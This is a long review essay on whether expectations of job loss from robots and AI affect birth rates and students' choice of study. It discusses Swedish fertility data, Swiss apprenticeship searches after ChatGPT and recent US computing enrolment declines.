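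The evidence is inconclusive, because better pay for some workers could have hidden the effect of fear among others. Sweden also has strong job protection and generous unemployment benefits, so its workers have less to fear than most. Matysiak and colleagues write that robot adoption in an industry reflects "group beliefs" about displacement, but they did not survey anyone about those beliefs. They conclude that robots can explain very little of the fall in Sweden's total fertility rate, from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024.

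### What women expected in 1997

Costanzo also built expectations into a model of when women have their first child. Each of 100,000 simulated women weighs the benefit of having a child against the opportunity cost, which changes over time as

dCₜ = σCₜ dWₜ + Γ(Cₜ) dNₜ

Cₜ is the opportunity cost at time t. The first term makes it fluctuate at random, by an amount that depends on σ. In the second term, dNₜ equals 1 when new robots arrive and 0 otherwise, and Γ is the change they cause.

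Costanzo tried two versions. In one, robots make the opportunity cost fluctuate more or less, which alters the value of waiting. A 20% change in these fluctuations moved the average age at birth by less than four days. In the other, robots raise or lower the opportunity cost itself. When they changed employment by 5%, births came about 0.2 years later in a mainly mid-skilled population, 0.1 years earlier in a low-skilled one and 0.3 years earlier in a high-skilled one. Childlessness rose by around 0.8% in the mid-skilled population and fell by about as much in the high-skilled one.

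The tiny effect of uncertainty depends on the assumption that robots raise it by 20%. Costanzo had no estimate of how much robots add to uncertainty about work, so he took the figure from an index of expected swings in share prices during the dot-com boom. People who expect AI to transform their occupation may face a much larger increase. They may also be waiting to find out one thing, whether their job will survive, rather than facing a cost that always fluctuates.

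Costanzo used a 1997 survey to decide which women gain from robots and which lose. The survey asked people in several countries whether new technologies such as computers and robots would increase or reduce the number of jobs over the next few years, on a five-point scale. Among the 8,330 women aged 18 to 45 in his analysis, those with a medium amount of schooling were the most pessimistic, but the difference was small. He estimated that their answers were about a third of a point more pessimistic than those of women with the least and the most schooling.

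The model then rescales this small difference to span the full range from the largest loss to the largest gain. It therefore treats women who were only less worried than others as women whose prospects improve. The survey determines which women gain and which lose in the simulations, but not how much.

The question was also about jobs nationwide, and people often expect others to lose work but not themselves. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports this pattern for AI in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 73% of American adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Yet the workers surveyed by Hartley and colleagues put the risk to their own jobs over two years at only about 20% on average.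 The periods and age groups differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the two questions measure different beliefs.

Costanzo defends the survey by citing van Hoorn (2022), who found that people in more routine and automatable jobs gave more pessimistic answers. The answers therefore probably contain some information about personal risk, but they don't measure how likely any woman thought she was to lose her own job. They also didn't come from the mothers in the regional data, many of whom were children in 1997. The model shows how expectations could change the timing of births, but it doesn't test whether they did.

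### From robots to AI

Matysiak and colleagues expect generative AI to lead to "further substantial postponement of family formation", because it seems to reduce the number of first jobs for young graduates. Their results for robots give this prediction only limited support, because robots mostly replaced routine factory work, and highly educated Swedes were no less likely to have a first or second child as robots spread. AI can do much of graduates' work, so it could reduce births in a group that robots did not harm.

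*Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) describes several other ways AI could affect births. Women and highly educated people are more likely to have jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks, but AI may also make many of these workers more productive. The effect on births would depend on couples' combined earnings and on how the gender pay gap changes.

Working hours matter as well. Employers can use AI to schedule shifts and monitor staff, which may make work more flexible or make it harder for parents to disconnect from work. Adserà cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues, which suggests that some workers whose jobs AI complements may work longer hours. Machines might save parents time at home. In another study she cites, 65 AI researchers in Japan and the United Kingdom estimated that automation could take over 39% of the time people spend on domestic tasks within a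 decade. They thought 44% of housework could be automated but only 28% of care, which takes up much of a new parent's time.

Adserà concludes that AI could either widen or narrow differences in fertility between groups. Almost all of her labour-market argument concerns changes in pay, hours and housework, which could affect births even if nobody had feared AI beforehand.

The spread of remote work shows that a change in people's jobs can raise births. In a US survey reported in *Work from Home and Fertility* (Davis, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026), women aged 20 to 39 said how a lasting change in their ability to work from home would affect the number of children they planned. Gaining that ability raised the number by 0.15 on average, and losing it lowered the number by 0.10. The answers concern an imagined change, like those in the Florence and Oslo experiments.

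Davis and colleagues also compared actual births among American women aged 25 to 40 across states and occupations, before and after the pandemic. Where the share of job advertisements offering remote work rose by ten percentage points more, the yearly birth rate rose by about 4.5%. If remote work caused this, its growth since the pandemic led to 68,000 extra births in 2024. Commenting on an earlier version of the study, the economist Emily Oster found the overall case compelling but noted that nobody had assigned remote work at random. Women who want children may choose occupations and states where they can work from home.

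Remote work also complicates any study of AI exposure and births. Many office jobs that AI could change can also be done from home. If births in these occupations did not fall after 2022, remote work might have offset a decline caused by fear about AI. A researcher who compared births in more and less exposed occupations without accounting for remote work could wrongly conclude that the fear had no effect.

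### Claims that AI anxiety is lowering births

Some commentators already blame AI for falling birth rates or predict that it will reduce them. Mind Matters (2025) reports the computer scientist Subhash Kak's forecast that births will keep falling as AI takes over more jobs, and the social scientists Brad Wilcox and Grant Martsolf's argument that men without good jobs are less likely to marry and stay married. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, Daniel Hess adds that AI companions may draw people away from dating. He presents these ideas as "intelligent speculations". All three arguments are mainly about what would happen if AI took jobs or replaced relationships, not about fear of job loss.

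*AI anxiety is undermining families* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by the family policy advocate Adrienne Schweer, makes the stronger claim that fear of AI is already keeping people from having children. It combines two surveys. In one, 43% of people who were having few or no children gave lack of money as the main reason. In the other, 24% of workers under 35 were deeply concerned about losing their jobs to AI, compared with 10% of those over 55.

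These figures don't show that the same people had both concerns. If 43% of a group cited money and 24% feared AI, about 10% would report both concerns even if the two were unrelated. A larger overlap still wouldn't show that AI was the reason they were short of money, since rent and childcare were already expensive before ChatGPT.

As of December 2026, no published study or poll appears to measure both people's fear of losing work to AI and their births or plans for children. Konduparty (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. Asking about the household is more useful for studying births than asking about the national job market, because a couple may depend on both partners' wages. But the published results do not relate the answers to plans for children.

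Capita's *Parents fear AI, but the risk to families is not evenly distributed* describes an October 2025 survey of American parents with children under 12. Of these, 44% expected AI to reduce their family's financial security and 19% expected AI to increase it. Because the respondents already had children, their answers can't explain why other people have none, though a question about having another child would have been informative.

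A survey for the finance company Credit Karma, published in the Miami Herald, found that 61% of Gen Z and millennial respondents had delayed, limited or reconsidered having children partly because of their finances. It also found that 71% thought the economy would not be stable enough within five years for them to start or enlarge a family comfortably. Their pessimism might be partly about AI, but it could equally be about prices, housing or politics.

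The evidence therefore does not show whether fear of AI has reduced births.

### Data that would answer the question

A useful study would follow the same people for several years, starting before they decide whether to have a child. Each year, researchers would ask them for the probability that they will lose their job to AI within five years, and separately for the probability that their partner will. They would also ask how long participants would expect to be out of work, what their next job would pay, and what work they think a child born now will find. Students and people looking for a first job need a different question, because they have no job to lose. *When AI threatens future careers* defines the threat as the belief that AI may reduce a person's future opportunities or make their skills less valuable, which is one possible basis for that question.

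Researchers would then link the answers to tax and birth records, as Matysiak and colleagues linked industries to births in Sweden. They could compare people with the same occupation, income, age and access to remote work but different beliefs about AI, and leave out anyone who had already lost work or pay. Partners' incomes should be stable too. Following people long enough would show whether those who put off a birth had the child later.

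Comparing each person's answers over time would control for lasting differences between people, such as general anxiety. A sudden event would help more. For example, an employer might announce that AI will replace one department in three years, but leave everyone's job and pay unchanged until then. Comparing births in that department with births in a similar one could show the effect of expecting a loss before it happens, much as the German benefit announcement did.

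Detecting an effect of AI worries on births would require a large study. Suppose one person in ten is very worried about AI, and the worry reduces their yearly chance of having a child from 7% to 6%. Researchers would need about 50,000 yearly observations, such as 10,000 people followed for five years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most opinion polls are far smaller and do not follow anyone long enough to count births.

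## Job prospects and the choice of study before ChatGPT

Job prospects affect whether people continue studying, what they study and whether they finish, and the same bad news can affect each decision differently. When a factory closes, a school leaver may enrol in college because there is little work nearby, but avoid the course that trains people to work in that factory. A student in her final year has already put most of the time and money into her degree, so she has less reason to choose a different subject than someone who has yet to start.

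### Asking students what they expect

Economists used to infer what students cared about from the majors they chose and the wages graduates earned. But choices alone can't show whether students who choose history over better-paid engineering love history or don't know what engineers earn.

In more recent studies, researchers ask students directly for the percentage chance that they will graduate in each field. Asking only for the intended major would miss a student who goes from 90% sure of history to 60%. The researchers also ask what students would expect to earn with each degree, including those they will probably never take.

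In *Determinants of College Major Choice*, Wiswall and Zafar (2011) put such questions to 488 undergraduates at New York University in 2010, showed them what Americans with degrees in different fields actually earned, and then asked the questions again. The two sets of answers were only a few minutes apart, so the students' tastes and the job market had no time to change.

On average, students had overestimated the pay of women with business or economics degrees by 31%, and of men with those degrees by 17%. They corrected their expectations of their own pay only slightly, perhaps because they thought the averages didn't apply to them. A student who had underestimated average pay in a field by 10% raised her own expected pay there by about 0.8%.

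Wiswall and Zafar asked students what they expected to earn in different fields and how likely they were to choose each one, both before and after showing them true earnings figures. In the first round, students who expected to earn 1% more in a field than in the humanities had 1.6% higher odds of choosing it over the humanities. But students who enjoy engineering may also expect to do well at it, which makes pay look more important than it is. Wiswall and Zafar removed the influence of lasting tastes by comparing each student's answers before and after, and the figure dropped to 0.15%.

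Suppose a student puts her chance of choosing business over humanities at 50%, then learns that business would pay her 10% more than she thought. That chance would rise to 54% under the higher estimate and to 50.4% under the lower one. The lower estimate was nearly twice as large among first- and second-year students, who lose less by switching.

About a third of the students did not change their chances of choosing any field. In a fuller model, Wiswall and Zafar found that tastes explained most of the choice. "Taste" here covers everything they did not measure, including how much a student enjoys the coursework and how hard it would be to switch.

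Students also disliked uncertain pay. When Wiswall and Zafar assumed that students were indifferent to risk, the estimated response to average pay was several times larger. This suggests that a technology could put students off a field by making its pay less predictable, even if they expected the same average pay. But the experiment did not change uncertainty separately from pay, so this conclusion depends on the model.

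### Pay and the chance of a job

Ersoy and Speer (2022), in *Opening the Black Box of College Major Choice*, ran a similar experiment with first-year students at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles. Most participants saw seven sets of facts about different majors, in random order, on topics such as earnings, employment, course difficulty and the share of women. When students updated their beliefs, they gave the new information a weight of between a third and two thirds. They changed their intended majors in response to changes in their expected chance of employment, but not in their expected earnings.

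The two experiments' findings on pay hardly conflict, because the small effect at New York University was not statistically significant in the full sample (p = 0.14). The Los Angeles students' beliefs about earnings were also roughly accurate on average, so the experiment had less to correct there than in their beliefs about employment, which were much further off. Their response was also weak because about a third of them were already certain of their major, and new facts rarely swayed those students.

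Students may also care more about having a job than about modest differences in pay. If so, experiments on pay understate how much a fear of technological unemployment could affect the choice of major. But Ersoy and Speer asked students for their intended major up to ten times, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

Both universities are private and selective, and students elsewhere may respond differently. Acton (2021), in *Community College Program Choices in the Wake of Local Job Losses*, cites a 2018 study by Baker and colleagues in which community-college students did respond to new information about job outcomes. (US community colleges mainly offer courses of two years or less.)

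### Majors in recessions

To find out whether students' actual choices follow the job market, Blom, Cadena and Keys (2015), in *Investment over the Business Cycle*, used a US government survey that asks graduates what they studied. They compared people who turned 20 in each year from 1960 to 2011, using the equation

ln Sₘₜ = βₘUₜ + ηₘ + γₘt + λₘt² + εₘₜ

Sₘₜ is the share of graduates with major m among those who turned 20 in year t, and Uₜ is the national unemployment rate that year. ηₘ accounts for some majors always being more popular than others, and the terms in t and t² account for slow trends, such as women's gradual entry into engineering. βₘ measures how far a major's share departs from its trend when unemployment is a percentage point higher.

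Among women, each extra percentage point of unemployment raised engineering's share by about 13% and lowered that of early and elementary education by about 6%. Engineering started from a small base, so business gained the most in absolute terms, with its share rising by more than 0.6 percentage points. Men moved towards engineering, accounting, business and the natural sciences, and both sexes moved away from education and sociology.

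Blom and colleagues added up the gains and losses across 38 groups of majors. For each one-point rise in unemployment, the total was 4.1 percentage points for women and 3.2 for men. This counts each move twice, as a loss to one major and a gain to another, so the net shift is about 2 in every 100 women and 1.6 in every 100 men. In a typical recession, when unemployment rises by three points, the shift would be about 6 women and 5 men in 100. The true number who switch could be higher, since moves in opposite directions cancel out.

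These students were reacting to a recession already under way, but a major's long-run pay predicted its gains in students better than how soon its graduates found work. As possible explanations, Blom and colleagues suggest that graduates in low-paying fields lose more when they enter a weak job market, and that students may look harder for career information in bad times. They did not measure what students believed, so they could not test either explanation directly.

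Their data also include only people who finished a degree. Recessions lead more people to attend and complete college, so part of the shift may come from a change in who graduates.

### Layoffs close to home

Acton tested whether people leaving Michigan's public high schools avoided community-college programmes related to jobs that local employers had just cut. Acton used records of about 735,000 people who left between 2009 and 2016. Employers' layoff notices did not list occupations, so Acton estimated them from national staffing patterns. For example, health jobs at the community-college level make up 54% of hospital employment, so Acton counted 100 layoffs at a hospital as 54 in health.

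One more layoff per 10,000 working-age residents reduced enrolment in related programmes by 0.8%. A one-standard-deviation increase in layoffs reduced it by 3.8%, or about 6 fewer students per 10,000 high-school graduates in an average group of programmes. Total enrolment in vocational programmes did not change noticeably. Students mostly switched to programmes that needed similar skills.

Students responded mainly to layoffs in their own county during their last year of high school. Layoffs elsewhere in the state had no clear effect, and neither did layoffs in the year after students left school. The lack of a clear effect from these later layoffs makes it unlikely that enrolment was already falling for another reason. It also suggests that students did not foresee those layoffs, though a single plant closure is harder to foresee than the spread of a new technology.

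US law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, so some students may have chosen a programme after the layoff was announced but before the jobs ended. Even then, they were responding to a definite loss at a named employer. Some of their parents may also have lost work, but if lower family income were the main reason for the change, fewer students would probably have enrolled at all.

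Avoiding a field after local layoffs can be a mistake. After layoffs in health care, students moved from health programmes into areas such as childcare, which tended to pay less. Yet earlier research that Acton cites found that health programmes in Michigan, especially nursing, had raised earnings substantially.

### The dot-com crash

Employment in US computer-related industries grew from about three million in 1990 to over four million in 2000, then fell by 15% after internet share prices collapsed. *Computer Science Degrees and Technology's Boom-and-Bust Cycle* (Johnson, 2018) reports that the number of computer science degrees has tended to rise in technology booms and fall steeply in busts.

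In *Local Labor Markets and Human Capital Investments*, Weinstein compared universities in places that depended on the industry to different degrees. In a 2017 working paper version, computer science degrees fell by about 8% after the crash at research universities where the industry's share of local jobs was among the highest in the country, but did not fall where that share was low. In the published version, which covers more industries, Weinstein also found effects across the United States on average, with larger effects near the affected employers.

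Weinstein tested whether students far from Silicon Valley responded less to the crash because they heard less about it. The test compared students from the San Jose and Austin areas, where computing was a major employer, with similar students from other places at the same universities. All had gone to college far from home and said staying close to home had not mattered to them. The two groups responded alike, so a lack of news does not seem to explain the local pattern. More likely, many students expected to work near home and therefore cared most about jobs there.

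The dot-com crash could have affected students' choices first through expected job losses and then through actual ones. Share prices began to fall in March 2000, but employment in computer services in Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, did not peak until 2001. A student who left computer science in the summer of 2000 was probably acting on expectations, while one who left in 2002 could see the layoffs. Both would appear in degree counts only when they graduated in another subject, so those counts can't distinguish between them. A fall in computer science degrees could also mean that more computer science students dropped out.

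The 2008 financial crisis had a similar local pattern. Business degrees fell by 13% at private universities in areas with the most finance jobs and by 4% in areas with the fewest. However, Blom and colleagues found that students moved towards business in the average recession. Students seem to see a field such as business as a safe choice when the whole economy is weak, but to avoid it when its own employers are in trouble.

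### Robots and college enrolment

Industrial robots seem to have led more Americans to continue studying. *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment* (Di Giacomo and Lerch, 2023) compared local labour markets where robots spread at different rates and estimated that four people enrolled in college for every additional robot. Most of the increase was at community colleges, and graduates shifted towards more applied fields.

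Di Giacomo and Lerch attribute the increase in enrolment mainly to robots reducing the demand for workers without degrees, which meant that people gave up less by studying. They found that a rise in the extra pay graduates earn mattered less. A person could therefore have enrolled because no factory job was available, without any view about the future effects of robots.

Di Giacomo and Lerch gave more weight to expectations when they summarized an earlier version of the paper for the London School of Economics. They wrote that even young people whom automation had not yet affected enrolled because they saw the pay gap widening. But the widening gap was itself a visible change in the job market, so these students were not necessarily acting on a forecast.

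The summary also put the effect at five students per robot, or one student for every three displaced workers, which implies that each robot displaced 15 workers. Yet the summary cites research by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which about 120,000 new robots eliminated half a million jobs, or roughly four jobs each. The estimate of students per robot may still be right, but the share of displaced workers it represents is unclear.

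Gunadi and Ryu (2023), in *How Do People Respond When They Know That Robots Will Take Their Jobs?*, also found that college enrolment was about 2.5% higher where exposure to robots was 10% higher. Despite the title, they measured exposure to robots, not what people knew or feared.

There is less evidence on how job prospects affect whether students finish their studies. Gunadi and Ryu found that people who grew up with more robots nearby were more likely to get a degree, but that result reflects both enrolling and staying enrolled. Acton found no sign that layoffs changed how many credits community-college students completed.

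The effect on enrolment may also have weakened. In *Post-2011 Labor Market Shifts and the Decline of Community College Enrollment*, Stoup, a college administrator, argues that recessions, job losses and automation no longer raised community college enrolment as they had before the Great Recession. The argument concerns total enrolment, so robots could still have raised it in some places while other causes reduced it overall.

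### How large and how fast a response to expect

If AI affected computing jobs about as much as the dot-com crash did, the earlier estimates suggest that computer science degrees would fall by around 8% in the most exposed areas, or by 16 a year at a university that normally awards 200. Larger job losses could have a larger effect. AI could also threaten programmers everywhere at once, so degrees might also fall at universities far from technology firms, which escaped the decline after 2000.

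A forecast alone should have a smaller effect, judging by the experiments on pay. If students came to expect 20% lower pay in a field, the New York estimate implies that their odds of choosing it would fall by only about 3%. A forecast that there will be no jobs could have a larger effect, but none of the enrolment studies separates a change in beliefs from a change in jobs.

In Michigan, the enrolment choices of students who had not yet chosen a programme changed in the year after the layoffs. Changes in the degrees awarded take longer to appear. Delaware changed its banking laws in 1981 to attract finance companies, but the first students who could have considered the new jobs before starting college entered in autumn 1982 and graduated in 1986. The share of business degrees at nearby universities eventually rose by 15%.

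On the same timetable, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have affected first-year enrolment from autumn 2023. Students already at college could have switched subjects sooner. Those who entered that autumn would normally finish a four-year degree in 2027.

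## AI and the choice of what to study since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while many Swiss teenagers were looking for apprenticeships to start the following summer. About two thirds of young people in Switzerland take this route after compulsory school, at around 15 or 16. They choose one of about 240 occupations and spend three or four years learning skills mostly specific to it. ChatGPT had not yet had time to affect the job market, so if it changed what these teenagers looked for, they were acting on expectations rather than on losses they could see.

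### Searches for Swiss apprenticeships

*This Time It's Different* (Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2023) uses daily searches on the national website where most Swiss training firms advertise vacancies. It compares searches before ChatGPT's launch with searches from then until June 2023, allowing for the month, the year, the day of the week, school holidays and each occupation's usual popularity. After the launch, searches were about 8% lower than these factors would predict. They fell by 14% for occupations with mainly cognitive tasks and by 5% for manual ones.

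The pattern of declines fits what people would have noticed when they first tried ChatGPT, which wrote fluently but was bad at arithmetic. Searches fell by 15% for the quarter of occupations that demand the most skill in the local language, and by 5% for the quarter that demand the least. For mathematical skill, they fell by 6% for the most demanding quarter and 13% for the least. Searches also fell more for occupations that earlier research had rated as hard to automate (11%) than for those it had rated as easy to automate (7%).

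Goller and colleagues found no significant change in the number of places firms offered, which might otherwise have explained why teenagers searched less. They estimated that vacancies rose by about 4%, with a margin of error from a 5% fall to a 13% rise. Controlling for vacancies barely changed the estimated fall in searches.

The main weakness of this before-and-after design is its lack of an untreated group. The whole country heard about ChatGPT at about the same time, so nobody can show how teenagers would have searched without it. Manual occupations are an imperfect comparison because searches for them fell too. If ChatGPT also caused that fall, the gap of about 9 points between cognitive and manual occupations understates its effect on the cognitive ones. If something else reduced teenagers' searches that winter, the overall figure of 8% overstates ChatGPT's effect. Goller and colleagues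 found no drop in the weeks before the launch, so a decline already under way is an unlikely explanation.

How long the drop lasted is also unclear. The main equation adjusts for each year separately. If these are calendar years, the adjustment for 2023 absorbs any fall that continued throughout that year, and the 8% figure comes mainly from comparing December 2022 with December 2021. A separate week-by-week analysis shows that searches were lower for ten weeks after the launch.

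The percentages are also approximate. Goller and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the number of daily searches for each occupation in each region. Many of these counts were zero, which has no logarithm, so they presumably added a constant such as 1 to every count. That would make the same percentage fall look larger in a popular occupation. With a constant of 1, a 20% fall from 50 searches a day would appear as about 22%, but a 20% fall from one search a day would appear as only about 10%. This could explain some of the gap between cognitive and manual occupations if more people search for office jobs than for the typical trade.

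In the journal version, *This time it's different* (2025), Goller and colleagues added other methods. One of these typically compares the sudden change in searches at ChatGPT's launch with any change at the same date in other years. They again found that searches fell strongly in the short and medium term, especially for cognitive occupations and those that demand language skills.

But the number of signed apprenticeship contracts did not fall. Goller and colleagues had thought in their working paper that it might, because in an earlier study a boost to the reputation of certain occupations had led to more searches and then to more contracts the following year. After ChatGPT, firms seem to have filled their places with weaker applicants instead. If 150 people would normally compete for 100 places and 8% of them look elsewhere, the remaining 138 are still enough to fill every place. Goller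 and colleagues found that applicants' quality declined, particularly in the commercial employee apprenticeship, which trains people for office work and is the largest in the country.

Goller told Swissinfo that adolescents do not see three years of training as worthwhile if AI is likely to replace them afterwards. That is plausible, but search records do not include people's reasons. Some teenagers may have feared being replaced, and others may have disliked the idea of working with AI all day.

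### Fear of replacement and dislike of AI

Choice experiments can separate these motives. *How Scary Is the Risk of Automation?* (Cattaneo, Gschwendt and Wolter, 2024) reports one with almost 6,000 participants. It found that people would give up almost 20% of the median salary to work in an occupation with a 10-point lower risk of automation. Men, younger people and the better educated would give up less. According to *Generative AI and Career Choices* (Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner, 2026), the figure in the journal version is 34% for a 20-point difference.

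These sums are too large to reflect expected lost pay alone. Even if people whose occupation was automated never earned anything again, lowering the risk by 20 percentage points would be worth only about 20% of their salary. The respondents may dislike risk, or value their work for reasons other than money. They may also be more willing to give up hypothetical pay than real pay.

Gschwendt and colleagues ran a similar experiment in early 2025 with 7,285 Swiss adolescents aged about 15, most of whom were choosing a career path or had just chosen one. Each chose three times between two training programmes, which could be apprenticeships or degrees. The programmes led to occupations that differed in four ways:

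- monthly pay (6,500, 7,000 or 7,500 Swiss francs)
- the risk that technology would completely replace the occupation within five years (10%, 30% or 50%)
- the share of tasks done with generative AI (10%, 40% or 70%)
- whether workers were expected to keep training

The adolescents wanted 853 francs more a month, or 12% of a typical salary, to accept a risk of replacement 20 percentage points higher. They wanted only 113 francs more, or 1.6%, to use AI for an additional 20 percentage points of their tasks. The two increases are not equivalent, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that replacement worried them far more than using AI did.

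Their view of AI also depended on the risk of replacement. In occupations with the lowest risk, they would give up 101 francs a month to use AI for 20 percentage points more of their tasks. Where the risk was 20 points higher, they wanted an extra 117 francs a month to accept the same increase. They also liked moderate use of AI but disliked heavy use. Between 10% and 40% of tasks, each 20-point increase was worth 215 francs to them, but between 40% and 70% they wanted 462 francs to accept it. Perhaps they assumed that they would soon be replaced in a job done mostly with AI, whatever the stated risk.

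Girls wanted almost four times as much money as boys in return for using AI more (187 francs compared with 49), and school grades, preferred track and preferred tasks did not explain the difference. Adolescents who wanted to work with their hands were also more averse to AI. Some of the movement away from office apprenticeships could therefore come from people who would not enjoy the work, as well as from those who expect it to disappear.

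The experiment can't show how many teenagers would change occupation. Gschwendt and colleagues say they were measuring preferences, not predicting careers. They also kept the range of pay narrow because larger differences had dominated the choices in a pilot, which suggests that high pay can outweigh a fear of automation. The teenagers also saw an exact automation risk for each occupation, which nobody can look up in real life.

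### News about ChatGPT

Huseynov (2023), in *ChatGPT and the Labor Market*, tested how news about AI and jobs affects students' salary expectations by showing 716 US students either optimistic or pessimistic excerpts from an article about ChatGPT and jobs. Before and after reading, the students estimated the probability that their starting salary would be above $59,600, the median for college graduates.

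The pessimistic excerpts reduced this probability by about 10% on average, so a student who had said 60% might now say 54%. It fell by about 4% among those who read the optimistic excerpts. Students' expected salaries did not change in either group. Students may have become less sure of their future pay without expecting it to be lower, and Wiswall and Zafar's results suggest that uncertainty about pay can discourage them from choosing a field.

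The small drop after good news could mean that any mention of AI unsettles students, since both groups read about it, or only that people answer differently the second time. The gap between the groups is more reliable because the excerpts were assigned at random. Students outside science and technology reacted more strongly to bad news than to good news. Huseynov did not ask whether anyone would change major, and the exercise took about four minutes, so the experiment shows a change in beliefs but not in choices.

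### What American students report

In Gallup's October 2025 survey for the Lumina Foundation, 16% of students said they had changed field because of AI. According to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026), 47% had given changing at least a fair amount of thought, including 70% of technology students and 52% of engineering students. Gallup reports that students on two-year associate degrees were more likely than bachelor's students both to have considered changing (56% and 42%) and to say they had done so (19% and 13%).

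US colleges had 15.5 million undergraduates in spring 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026), which draws on records from nearly every college. If 16% of them had switched because of AI, that would be about 2.5 million people. But four-year colleges lost about 54,000 undergraduates in computing between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025, and no other field that AI threatens has had a comparable decline.

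Both figures could still be roughly right. Students who leave a field and students who join it cancel out in enrolment totals, and some changes happen within a broad field, as when Timperman moved from business analytics to marketing. Gallup did not ask whether students were moving away from AI or towards it, so a business student who adds data skills and a programmer who leaves for nursing would both count. But someone who had several reasons for changing might name AI because it was the one in the news. Gallup also recruited respondents from an opt-in online panel, whose members may differ from other students. The 16% is better read as the share who think AI played a part than as the number of changes it caused.

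### Two analyses of enrolment

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs compared majors by how much AI threatens the jobs their graduates usually get. Lichtenberg (2026), in *College students are voting with their feet on AI*, reports that enrolment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10% in the 2025–26 academic year, while health care and engineering grew by about 3% on average. Across more than 180 majors, those at higher risk tended to lose students. The economists found no such pattern before 2024–25.

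Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They sorted 39 groups of degrees into five equal sets by AI exposure and found that enrolment in the most exposed set was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. Enrolment in that set rose slightly in the last year, although computing enrolment fell by 8%.

One reason for the difference is how each team treats engineering. Eckhardt and Goldschlag use the exposure score by Eloundou and colleagues, which counts tasks that AI could speed up, whether or not it would replace the worker. Engineering scores high on this measure, but Goldman's economists treat it as fairly safe. If computing loses 8 students while engineering gains 3 and business gains 6, total enrollment in exposed fields rises by 1. Students could be avoiding the exposed field they consider risky and joining exposed fields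 they consider safe.

The period also matters, because comparing 2025 with 2017 includes five years before ChatGPT, when computing was booming. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also found that more exposed degrees tended to grow less over the last year alone. They describe this trend as statistically insignificant, but at 1.9 times its standard error, it only just missed the usual threshold. In both analyses, students left computing but there was no general move away from exposed degrees. The analyses differ on whether a wider pattern is emerging, and one year of data is too little to tell.

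High pay may also keep students in fields exposed to AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that graduates with the most exposed degrees earn the most, and students may accept some risk of replacement for a higher salary, as the Swiss adolescents did when the pay gap was wide enough.

### How far computing has fallen

Published figures for computing vary because they count different things. Jacob Light, an economist at the Hoover Institution, analysed more than 50 million course sections at 1,019 US colleges. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports that he found a 4.6% drop at the average college in enrolment in computer science classes, including students majoring in other subjects. A Computing Research Association (CRA) survey covers 83 university departments that have reported every year since 2020. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build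 massive computer-science departments* (2026) gives figures for computer science bachelor's programmes only, while the Clearinghouse's broader category also includes subjects such as information technology.

| Measure | Source | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing undergraduates at four-year colleges, autumn 2025 | The Next Web | −8.1% |
| Students on computer science bachelor's programmes, 2025 | MarketWatch | −11% |
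| Enrolment in computer science classes at the average college, 2025–26 | The Next Web | −4.6% |
| All computer science majors in 83 departments, 2025 | CRA | −4.1% |
| New computer science majors in the same departments, 2025 | CRA | −12.9% |

The last two rows show that totals change slowly. Most students in a department chose it in earlier years, so a large fall in new majors has a much smaller effect on the total at first. The number of degrees takes even longer to change. Computer science degrees from the CRA's departments rose by 12.8% in 2025 to a record, because most of those graduates had started before or around the time ChatGPT appeared.

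The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published on 29 October, shows a steeper decline in autumn 2026, with enrolment in computer and information science down 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Enrolment in health majors grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges and 4.3% at two-year colleges. If the computing figure for four-year colleges holds, they will have lost almost a fifth of their computing undergraduates in two years. That would be a larger fall than the 8% drop in degrees in the places the dot-com crash hit hardest, though enrolments and degrees are not strictly comparable.

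*Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (Palmer and Knott, 2026) notes that only about 46% of institutions had sent in data, so the autumn figures may change. The revision could be large, but only an extremely large one would turn the 12% fall into growth.

Students at Carleton College in Minnesota must choose a major by the end of their second year. The senior class has 73 computer science majors and the junior class has 34, according to MarketWatch (2026). One small college proves little by itself, but comparing its classes separates recent choices of major from earlier ones, whereas national totals combine them.

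Students who avoid a computer science degree may still want to learn about AI. TechSpot reports that the number of computer science majors at the University of California fell by 6% in 2025 to 12,652, still nearly double the number a decade earlier. San Diego was the only campus where the number did not fall and the only one that had launched an AI major, according to Government Technology's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s*. Professors elsewhere told the Associated Press that they were busier than ever teaching AI to students from other subjects (Fortune, 2026). Some students who would once have chosen computer science may instead be studying AI, data science, or another subject with an AI minor. If so, AI has changed which skills they think are worth learning but has not driven them away from technology.

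### Other reasons for the decline

Light treats his findings as descriptive and lists five possible causes: a weaker market for junior developers, doubts about the value of the degree, weaker preparation in mathematics, demographic changes linked to immigration, and the growth of data science. His data can't separate them, and only some involve beliefs about AI.

Visas are one of the easier explanations to test for the 12.9% fall in new computer science majors. Foreign students made up about 13% of computer science undergraduates in the CRA's 2025 survey. If their number had dropped by a fifth and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen by 2.6%. To explain the whole fall, their number would have had to drop almost to zero. Two-year colleges enrol few foreign students, yet their computing programmes shrank as fast as those at four-year colleges in autumn 2026.

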